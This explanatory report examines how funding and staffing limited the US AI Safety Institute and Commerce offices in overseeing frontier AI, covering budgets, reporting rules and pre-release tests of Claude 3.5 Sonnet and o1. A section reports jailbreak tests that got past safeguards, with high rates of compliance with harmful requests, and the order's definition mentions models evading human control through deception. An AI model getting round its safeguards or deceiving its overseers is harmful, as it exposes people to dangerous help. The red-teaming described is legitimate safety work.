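# Underfunding of the US AI Safety Institute and Commerce Offices as a Limit on Oversight of Frontier AI

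## What was the Commerce Department asked to do with information about frontier AI models?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the US Department of Commerce to find out what the developers of the most powerful AI models were building and to work out how to test such models for danger. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, based on the Constitution and on powers that Congress has already granted. It provides no new money, and a later president can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

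Two offices in the department shared most of the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive goods, was to collect reports from the developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory that also writes voluntary standards, was to work out how to test the models. NIST soon had a new AI Safety Institute to do this.

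"Frontier models" are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The order's term is "dual-use foundation model", which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and works across many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing them.

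### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a model of this kind. Companies could therefore have to report before training began, and they had to keep reporting for as long as the work continued.

A company had to tell the government what it was training or planning to train, and how it protected the training process from physical and digital intrusion. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them. The weights are the trained model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. The company also had to share the results of its red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find flaws and harmful behavior, and describe what it had done in response.

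The red-teaming was meant to follow guidance from NIST, which had 270 days to write it, until 26 July 2024. Reports were therefore due six months before there was an agreed way to produce their most important part. Until the guidance was ready, Biden asked companies for the results of any tests they had already run in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no result to report, and the interim wording did not require it to run the test.

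A definition based on what a model can do is hard to apply before the model has been tested, so the order also had a cruder trigger, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower.

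Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too, whether or not they trained anything. They owed the government the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data center, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. Dividing one threshold by the other gives a sense of scale:

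$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, a cluster just large enough to require reporting would take about 29 days to train a model just large enough to require reporting. A single processor doing $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need about 3,000 years.

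Very few companies were near these thresholds. In September 2024, BIS estimated in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The order targeted the next generation of models. Staff would have had few reports to read, though these would have been long and technical.

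Section 4.2 also required the department to propose rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Under these rules, the companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could aid malicious hacking.

### What BIS and NIST were each to do

BIS spends most of its effort on export controls, licensing foreign sales of goods with military uses and pursuing violators. It got the developers' reports because it also surveys American industry under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep the country's factories and suppliers ready for national defense. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. An earlier president had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS. On 26 January 2024, two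 days before the deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning dual-use foundation models.

Biden had asked for ongoing reports, which a single survey could not provide. Under a rule that BIS proposed in September 2024, companies would email BIS each quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about training, weights, test results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by no longer requiring all the machines to be in one data center and by raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated that the reporting would take all companies together 5,000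 hours a year.

Because the Defense Production Act concerns the industrial base, BIS's reasons for wanting the information in the Federal Register notice focus on the needs of defense suppliers. BIS wanted to know whether American companies were building enough of these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough to go into military equipment. It also wanted to know about hazardous capabilities that developers had found, so that the government could decide whether to invest in countering them and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate. But if an answer is worrying, the only next step the proposed rule sets out is for BIS to ask more questions.

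NIST's tasks under section 4.1 were technical. It was to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary handbook for organizations that build or use AI, and another companion to its guidance on secure software development. It was to start work on benchmarks for measuring harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to set out procedures for developers to red-team their own models. It was also to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help provide testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests.

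The AI Safety Institute came shortly after the order. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, testified to Congress in May 2024 that the vice president and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had announced it in November 2023 (*Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*). On paper, the two halves of the department's work fitted together, with NIST and the institute establishing what a good test was, developers running it, and BIS receiving the results.

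Neither office got the power to license a model, set conditions on its release or stop it. BIS drew on an authority to gather information, and NIST's guidance is not binding. The White House's *Department of Commerce*, a chapter of the president's budget for 2025, said that "regulators considering rulemaking and enforcement" would use the institute's guidance, which left enforcement to others. This has not changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's web page under its present name, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among its tasks. On one view, this lack of legal power limited oversight more than any lack of money did.

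### How a federal office gets its money

Biden could assign the work by order, but he could not fund it that way. A federal agency may spend only the money Congress grants it by law, called an appropriation. The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024. The president sends Congress a budget request some months before the fiscal year begins, usually in February or March. Congress may then give an agency more or less than the president requested, or nothing for a particular item.

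Congress often fails to finish its spending bills by 1 October. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds agencies near the previous year's funding level and usually leaves new requests unfunded. This causes much more trouble for an office that has just received a new duty than for one with settled duties, because the new duty is the part that goes unfunded.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* lists BIS funding of $191.0 million for fiscal 2023 and the same amount for fiscal 2024. The 2024 figure was the continuing-resolution level, the only one available when BIS drew up the request, although that fiscal year had already begun. For fiscal 2025, BIS asked for $223.4 million, including $8.9 million, along with 10 positions, for the AI order. It also estimated that pay rises, rent and other rising costs would add $18.2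 million to the cost of its existing programs, so flat funding would force it to cut something.

Staff numbers can count either positions or full-time equivalents (FTE). A position is a job that the budget funds, whether or not anybody holds it, while an FTE is one person-year of work. BIS had 585 positions and 556 FTE in its 2024 figures. If an agency gets a new position on 1 October and the recruit starts in April, that position yields half an FTE in its first year. Ten new positions for the AI order would therefore not have meant ten people reading reports immediately.

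Biden signed the order four weeks into fiscal 2024, long after he had sent Congress his budget request for that year. The first regular request that could include money for the order was for fiscal 2025, when the White House sought $65 million for the Commerce Department's work on AI and Locascio put NIST's need at $50.0 million. That fiscal year began eleven months after the order and eight months after BIS sent out its survey. Until then, the two offices depended on any money Congress added on its own initiative or the department could move from other work. Even if Congress had granted the whole request on the first day of fiscal 2025, the offices would have had less than four months to spend it on the order's tasks before Trump revoked the order.

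### The order of events

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: The administration announces the AI Safety Institute at NIST.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issues its compulsory survey of developers.
- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes its proposed rule on quarterly reporting and invites comments until 11 October. The rule was still only a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies.
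- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the instrument as Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of Biden's orders.
- June 2025: Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He wanted it to attend more to the potential of commercial AI while it went on evaluating safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).
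- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the order in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found several of them still using both terms in December.
- By 12 October 2026: The institute has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Trump's September order is the likely reason. The institute still belongs to the Commerce Department, although its staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

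### The argument about capacity

The argument from underfunding is that full, truthful and timely reporting by every developer under section 4.2 would have achieved little, because the offices receiving the reports lacked the staff, skills, computing, secure systems and money to analyze them or act on what they found.

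## How much money has Congress given the AI Safety Institute?

Congress has never raised NIST's research budget to pay for the institute. It let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in fiscal 2024 and again in fiscal 2026, but cut NIST's laboratory budget in both years. For fiscal 2025 it passed only a continuing resolution, and NIST planned to put $10.0 million of its existing money into AI. Biden had requested another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work that year, which Congress did not fund. Trump has requested $28.0 million for the institute in fiscal 2027, and Congress had not decided on that request as of early December 2026.

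### The first $10 million

The $10 million figure came from four senators, Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell. In a letter dated 5 January 2024, three months into the fiscal year, they asked the Senate's appropriators to include that sum for the institute (Office of Senator Young, 2024). They understood that NIST would use it to hire experts in red-teaming and evaluating model capabilities, speed up work on testing environments, form a joint research center, and support a consortium of outside organizations. They called it "initial funding" and did not explain how they chose the amount.

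Biden signed the year's spending package on Saturday 9 March, according to Ripon Advance, a political news site. The fiscal year was already more than five months old. The four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. However, MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that NIST could spend "up to" $10 million, and that the sum had to cover NIST's own AI responsibilities as well as founding the institute.

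"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could have spent $3 million on the institute, or nothing, and still have obeyed Congress. When appropriators want to guarantee a sum, they write "no less than", as they did for NIST's AI research two years later.

The institute's $10 million came from NIST's existing research funds, not from an increase by Congress. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a presentation by the acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office, listed the money as a "reprogramming," which means moving money from one activity to another within the same account. That account pays for NIST's laboratories, whose work ranges from keeping the official time to studying how buildings burn, so funding the institute left less for other work.

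### NIST's own budget

NIST was already cutting back when it had to find the money. How badly depends on which figure one uses, because Congress loads NIST's budget with earmarks. These are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, and at NIST the money passes straight through to outside organizations. NIST cannot spend it on its own staff or equipment. Gates and Szakal (2026), in a later *NIST Budget Update*, carried the figures forward to fiscal 2026. In millions of dollars, they run as follows:

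| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 |
| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 |
| Total without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 |
| Laboratory programs | 890.5 | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 |
| Buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |

The 2024 cut can be 10%, 6% or 4%:

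$$\text{Total:}\quad \frac{1{,}627.3-1{,}460.0}{1{,}627.3}=\frac{167.3}{1{,}627.3}\approx 10.3\%$$

$$\text{Without earmarks:}\quad \frac{1{,}232.5-1{,}157.0}{1{,}232.5}=\frac{75.5}{1{,}232.5}\approx 6.1\%$$

$$\text{Laboratories:}\quad \frac{890.5-857.2}{890.5}=\frac{33.3}{890.5}\approx 3.7\%$$

The 10% figure is the least useful here because more than half of the fall, $91.8 million out of $167.3 million, was in earmarks that NIST could not have used for AI. The total can be misleading in later years too. It fell by 21% in 2025, when laboratory funding did not change, and rose by 60% in 2026, when laboratory funding fell. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science budgets, leaves earmarks out of most of its NIST figures for this reason (*FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology*, 2026).

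The laboratory line matters most for the institute because NIST took the $10 million from it. If NIST moved the full amount, its other laboratory work had $43.3 million less than the year before, a cut of 4.9%. Prices and wages were also rising, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* estimated that the agency would need another $26.0 million in its research account just to keep existing programs going.

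The same submission contains some evidence that money was not NIST's only problem. The agency carried $145.7 million of uncommitted research money into fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2023 the research account had 2,808 positions but only 2,490 person-years of work. Some of the leftover money must already have had a purpose (Congress had added $40 million for disaster relief in 2023, for example), so NIST could not simply have given it all to the institute. Still, NIST had so many unfilled hours that it would probably have taken a while to staff a new AI team, even with a generous appropriation.

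NIST's funding for buildings fared much worse than its laboratories' budgets, falling by 32% in 2024 to $87.8 million. According to Szakal, $54.6 million of that went to recurring annual costs, which left $33.2 million for repairs against a maintenance backlog of more than $1 billion. At that pace, it would take NIST about 30 years to clear the backlog, assuming no new repairs were needed. Szakal described the buildings and systems as "decaying", and listed steam, electrical and water systems among those that needed work. He also cited a 2023 report by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, that blamed "long-term, inadequate funding" of NIST's facilities.

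The repair backlog is better evidence that Congress had neglected NIST for years than that leaking roofs kept anyone from evaluating a model. Building repairs have their own account, so a new roof does not compete directly with the institute for money. Testing a language model also depends more on computers and skilled people than on a physics laboratory.

### The $47.7 million request

NIST's detailed submission for fiscal 2025 asked for an increase of $47.7 million for AI, slightly less than Locascio's $50.0 million. NIST already had a base of $35.0 million and 28 positions for AI research, standards and testing. The increase, which is sometimes mistaken for the institute's budget, was for both the institute and a wider program of AI research, testing facilities and technical guidance. NIST did not say how it would divide the money between them.

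The increase would have paid for 44 new positions: 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, four program managers and four administrative or technical support staff. Because recruitment would take time, NIST counted them as 33 full-time equivalents in the first year. The list included no biologists or chemists, although Biden's order had singled out biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. NIST has biologists and chemists in its other laboratories and could have hired outside experts, but the request did not provide for a permanent team of such specialists to judge a developer's test results.

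Pay and benefits for the new staff came to $5.7 million, only 12% of the increase. NIST planned to send more than half of the money outside the agency, with $14.0 million in grants and $13.5 million in research and development contracts. The plan was therefore to build up a field of research at least as much as an office. Another $5.1 million was for communications and utilities, and $2.8 million was for equipment.

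NIST also gave Congress a target for the number of benchmarks it would evaluate using newly developed AI testbeds. With the extra money, it expected to evaluate three in fiscal 2025, five in 2026, and 12 by 2029. Without it, NIST expected to evaluate none in any year. These projections show that its plan for testing infrastructure depended on money it did not have. They do not show that NIST expected to do no testing without the money, because the measure counts only work on new testbeds and agencies have every reason to make the consequences of a refusal look dire.

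Congress never took up the offer. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution for the whole fiscal year, which kept most accounts in this part of the budget at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The order that the money was meant to carry out had been revoked almost two months earlier.

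NIST had hoped to pay for the increase by dropping the previous earmarks. Its 2025 request put the savings into its own work, including AI and a $178.3 million renovation of a radiation laboratory. Congress dropped the earmarks from the 2025 budget but gave none of the savings to NIST's laboratories, whose funding stayed at $857.2 million.

NIST therefore turned to its existing funds. Szakal (2025) said in the *NIST Budget Update* that the agency planned to invest $10.0 million of its base research money in AI and $8.0 million in quantum technology. The AI sum was about a fifth of the requested increase, while the quantum sum was more than half of the $13.9 million requested. Szakal listed research, testing methods, guidance and standards among the uses of the AI money but did not name the institute, so $10.0 million is an upper estimate of the institute's share. NIST had also lost about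 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff, who were mostly recent hires.

### Fiscal 2026 and the $55 million figure

Trump's first full budget request, for fiscal 2026, would have cut NIST to $831.9 million, 28% below its 2025 level, and taken $150 million from its laboratories. Congress instead gave NIST $1,847.1 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee highlighted its rejection of the cuts in its summary of the law. But $663.2 million of this was earmarks, 66 times the most that NIST could spend on the institute. Most of the rest of the increase went to buildings, while funding for laboratory programs fell by $13.3 million.

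Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). A record-breaking government shutdown had taken up part of that time. NIST still needed approval for its spending plan before it could use the money. In late March, halfway through the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal reported that the plan was under review in the executive branch.

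Congress allowed "up to" $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through the institute, which caps the amount but guarantees no minimum. The figure comes from the law's explanatory statement, a document in which appropriators tell agencies how to divide the large sums in the law itself. Some accounts of the law credit the institute with $55 million, but the statement gives "no less than" that amount to NIST's continuing AI research and measurement science. *FY26 Appropriations*, Federal Budget IQ's analysis of the law's technology funding, quotes both passages.

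*NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) shows how the confusion arises, because it counts one office twice. It reports $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and $45 million for other AI research, "including the AI Safety Institute's work", but the Center is the AI Safety Institute under a new name.

The $55 million matters to the argument about underfunding because it shows that the institute was a small part of a larger AI program. Some of the tasks in Biden's order, such as writing guidance on risk management, were natural work for the rest of NIST, so $10 million a year is too low a figure for government spending on AI testing and standards. But NIST could not freely shift the rest of the money to the institute. The 2026 law tells agencies to follow the explanatory statement, and they need the appropriations committees' approval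 before they move money between listed programs.

NIST later gave the institute's budget as $11.0 million, $1 million above the ceiling. It did not explain the difference, which may reflect an adjustment for rising costs. By either figure, the institute's funding was about the same as two years earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

### The request for fiscal 2027

Trump wants to cut NIST's funding but increase the institute's. In a second presentation, in June 2026, Gates and Szakal (2026) said that his request would raise the institute's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST would use the money to test how commercial AI systems affect cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, analyze leading Chinese models, and assess how fast AI is advancing. The institute would also have the commercial purpose of speeding up innovation and helping American companies sell AI abroad.

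The increase would come from the rest of NIST's laboratory budget, which Trump's request would cut by about 16%, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million. Total laboratory funding, including the institute, would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Because the institute borrows specialists from those laboratories, it could have fewer people to call on even with a larger budget of its own.

Outside groups also pressed for more funding. On 21 April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent House appropriators a letter with 25 other signers, including Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank (ARI 2026). They asked Congress to raise both NIST's AI funding and the institute's share of it, but did not name a sum. They mostly cited American competitiveness and public trust in AI, and did not mention any particular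 test that the institute had failed to run for lack of money.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to Gates and Szakal, the bill would give the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than even Trump had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

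NIST is running on another continuing resolution until the two chambers agree. The resolution expires on 11 December 2026, and the final amounts are not settled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The institute therefore started the year with no assurance of the additional $17.0 million. If Congress extends the resolution for the whole year, as it did in 2025, requests for more AI testing money will have failed in the same way under presidents of both parties.

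### A bill to authorize $20 million a year

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the institute into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also change the institute's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

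An authorization sets out what an office is for and how much Congress may later give it, but the office cannot spend any money until Congress passes a separate appropriation. Congress can appropriate less than it has authorized, or nothing. It can also fund an office that no law has established, as it has done with the institute since 2024. So even if the bill became law, the institute would still need an appropriation to receive the $20 million. But the law would give it a firmer legal basis, making it harder for a future commerce secretary to close it or give it different work.

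Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and argued that the bill gave the institute too many responsibilities for that sum. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, about nine times the institute's current budget. The committee was also proposing to authorize $8 million a year less than Trump had already requested for 2027.

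Obernolte then withdrew the amendment. He said it was "not possible right now" to know exactly how much the institute needed, and that he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill. Obernolte offered and withdrew a second amendment, to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire, again conceding that he did not yet know the right number.

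His uncertainty is fair, and it applies to the whole debate over the institute's budget. The senators did not explain their $10 million figure in 2024, and the organizations that wrote to Congress in 2026 asked for more without saying how much. NIST's fiscal 2025 request is a better guide because it lists jobs, contracts and equipment, but the money was for developing tests and standards. NIST did not estimate the cost of examining each new frontier model before release, or of checking what developers report about their models.

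## Who worked at the institute, and what did it produce?

The institute is a small office that has done much of its work with borrowed experts and other organizations' tests. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart examined two American models before their release. It has since evaluated Chinese models, drafted guidance on testing, and worked with the company Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark. By November 2026 it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing at least some of its research, and was reporting informally to the White House.

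### The staff

NIST's web page on the institute lists its tasks but not the size of its staff. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), called the institute a "tiny" division but also gave no number.

The budget at least sets a rough upper limit. NIST's request for fiscal 2025 put the pay and benefits for 33 person-years of AI work at $5.7 million, or about $173,000 each. If the institute spent its whole $10 million a year on staff at that rate, it could employ

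$$\frac{10}{5.7/33}\approx 58\ \text{people}$$

The institute also has to pay for computing and outside contracts. If these took half the money, it could employ about 29 people. The true figure could be lower, because NIST's average covers IT specialists and administrators as well as computer scientists, and AI companies pay people who can test frontier models far more than that. But the estimate leaves out experts paid by other agencies, and the institute has relied heavily on them.

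Elizabeth Kelly was the director in 2024, when the institute signed its first agreements with developers. By March 2026 Andrew Kane was chief of staff, according to NIST's presentation on its AI work (2026). The presentation listed five areas of focus for the institute: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities could come under the last three, but NIST no longer described the office mainly in terms of that testing.

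Smith (2026) reported in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the institute was also recruiting that month. People had also left. ABC News mentioned "departures" from the institute without giving a number, and the figure for NIST's staff losses in 2025 does not show how many came from the institute.

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, proposed a new federally funded research center sponsored by the Commerce Department. It credited the institute with a base of expertise but argued that no federal body had the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth.

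### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The institute could not require companies to share their models, so it had to ask for access. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements.

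These agreements were voluntary, so the institute could test only the models that companies chose to share. BIS could require companies to give written answers, as it had in its January survey, but it had no team for testing models.

Two months later, Biden issued a national security memo that made the institute the government's main contact for developers who wanted their models tested. The memo also required the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, write guidance, create benchmarks, and send its safety findings to the president's national security adviser, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024). The advocacy group complained that Congress had not given the institute enough money for this work or established it in law. The institute had nonetheless published results on two models by 18 December.

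### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two models were Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The American and British institutes ran separate tests on each model, compared their results, and gave the companies their findings before release. The public got the results four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentioned the government tests but left out the results.

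NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* refers to the institutes having "a limited period" of access, without giving the number of days. NIST used the same words about o1.

Staff spent part of that time checking the tests themselves. According to the technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), they first ran a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that could make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and software, ran the full set of tests, and fixed a few more bugs they found in the results.

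In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The institutes' software gave it a task and a list of tools, then carried out each command it proposed and sent back the result until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Testers need access to a working model to run such a test, but they do not need its weights or an account of how the developer trained it.

The table gives the main scores, with the best result from the older models that the institutes used for comparison.

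| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

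**Hacking.** The American institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Claude passed 13 and the best comparison model 14, which is no real difference. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, the typical amount by which a score would vary with a different sample of tasks. For Claude's score it comes to about seven percentage points:

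$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325\times(1-0.325)}{40}}\approx 0.074$$

The o1 model passed 18 challenges, including every one that any comparison model passed and three cryptography problems that none of them solved. Each model made 400 attempts of up to 100 messages each, so most of the work had to be automated. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, then read transcripts of the attempts and judged how difficult and realistic the tasks were.

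The British institute used 47 challenges, and developed 32 of them privately so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. In the Claude test, it rated 14 of the 47 as suitable for a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Claude completed five tasks at that level, and its nearest rival completed four.

The published figures for o1 differ. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary for general readers, gives it 36% on the apprentice tasks, ten points behind the best comparison model. The full report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives both models 46%. The table uses the full report's figure. With so few tasks, the difference is only one or two successes, but a reader of the summary would think that o1 had done worse than the best comparison model.

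The American institute asked Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical knowledge for biology laboratories. Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software for analyzing them. It matched the experts at reading tables from research papers, but did significantly worse at interpreting figures, correcting laboratory procedures and planning the cloning of DNA. o1 performed broadly as well as the best models it was compared with, and it also improved with the extra software. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the o1 test.

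The danger of biological weapons prompted these tests, but none of the questions were about weapons. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that the tests covered only ordinary research tasks, and said a better measure would be to have people do laboratory work with and without the model's help. UK AISI also ran its own biological tests and kept the results private.

**Software and AI development.** Claude had the higher score in all three of these comparisons, while o1 scored well below the best comparison model in software engineering. In the American test, each model tried to improve another AI system, with 100% representing the best improvement by humans. Claude averaged 57% in November. In December the best comparison model scored 49%, although Claude was on the general list of models used for comparison. Either the institute left Claude out of that test, or Claude's score fell by at least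 eight points. A fall of that size would be a reason not to read much into small gaps, since the institutes said that results depended on the design of the agent as well as on the model.

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. These tests produced their clearest finding. The American team tried four jailbreaks, most of them based on publicly known methods, with little or no adaptation to the new model. An automated grader scored the answers from one (no help) to five (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored one, but with any of the four, at least half scored four or five.

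The British team found the same weakness. One attack, developed against the previous version of Claude, got the new version to comply with 77.8% of harmful requests on the first try and 97.8% within five tries. The attack did not make the model noticeably worse at difficult science questions.

A few people with limited time had found a serious weakness before release. Anthropic received the findings and released the model. NIST's summary mentions no change by the company in response, though it says a developer may have other protections against misuse. It also notes that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models, so delaying Claude alone would still have left people other models to jailbreak.

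The o1 exercise exposed a different problem with testing before release. OpenAI supplied a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public model and often made mistakes when using tools and formatting its answers. Staff had to adapt their software and run the full set of tests again. US AISI and UK AISI had tested an unfinished model, and they declined to draw conclusions about any other version.

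Both technical reports also warned against treating the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe to release. The institutes had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users to find better ways of using the models and getting past their safeguards. They wanted longer tests, more resources and continued monitoring after release. More money would have helped with resources, but the companies decided how long the institutes had to test models before launch.

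During the same months, the institute ran a practice exercise with its British and Singaporean counterparts on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had made publicly available. Technical experts from the three countries met weekly. According to NIST, they knew that two of their three benchmarks, on arithmetic and reading comprehension, were probably too easy to tell good models apart. The experts used these benchmarks anyway because the purpose was to learn how to test a model together.

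### Help from other agencies

The institute formalized its use of outside experts on 20 November 2024, the day after it published the Claude results. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group, which the institute would chair. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. They would contribute expertise and technical facilities, and work together to develop new tests and assess risks. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

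The taskforce partly addresses the complaint that NIST had requested no biologists or chemists for its AI program. A small office has little reason to employ its own nuclear physicists when the national laboratories have so many. But the taskforce's experts have other employers and duties, and the institute cannot set their priorities. The institute also still needs enough staff of its own to turn a physicist's concerns into tests for AI models.

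### Guidance on misuse and testing

By September 2024 the institute had also published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance for developers. SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 members in software and information, gave feedback on the draft in a letter to Kelly, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The institute later issued a second draft.

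The institute has since written more about how to test models. In early 2026 it sought comments on the draft practices in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Another paper covered the statistics of evaluating language models. In October 2026 the institute joined the NSA (2026) and others in publishing advice on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents.
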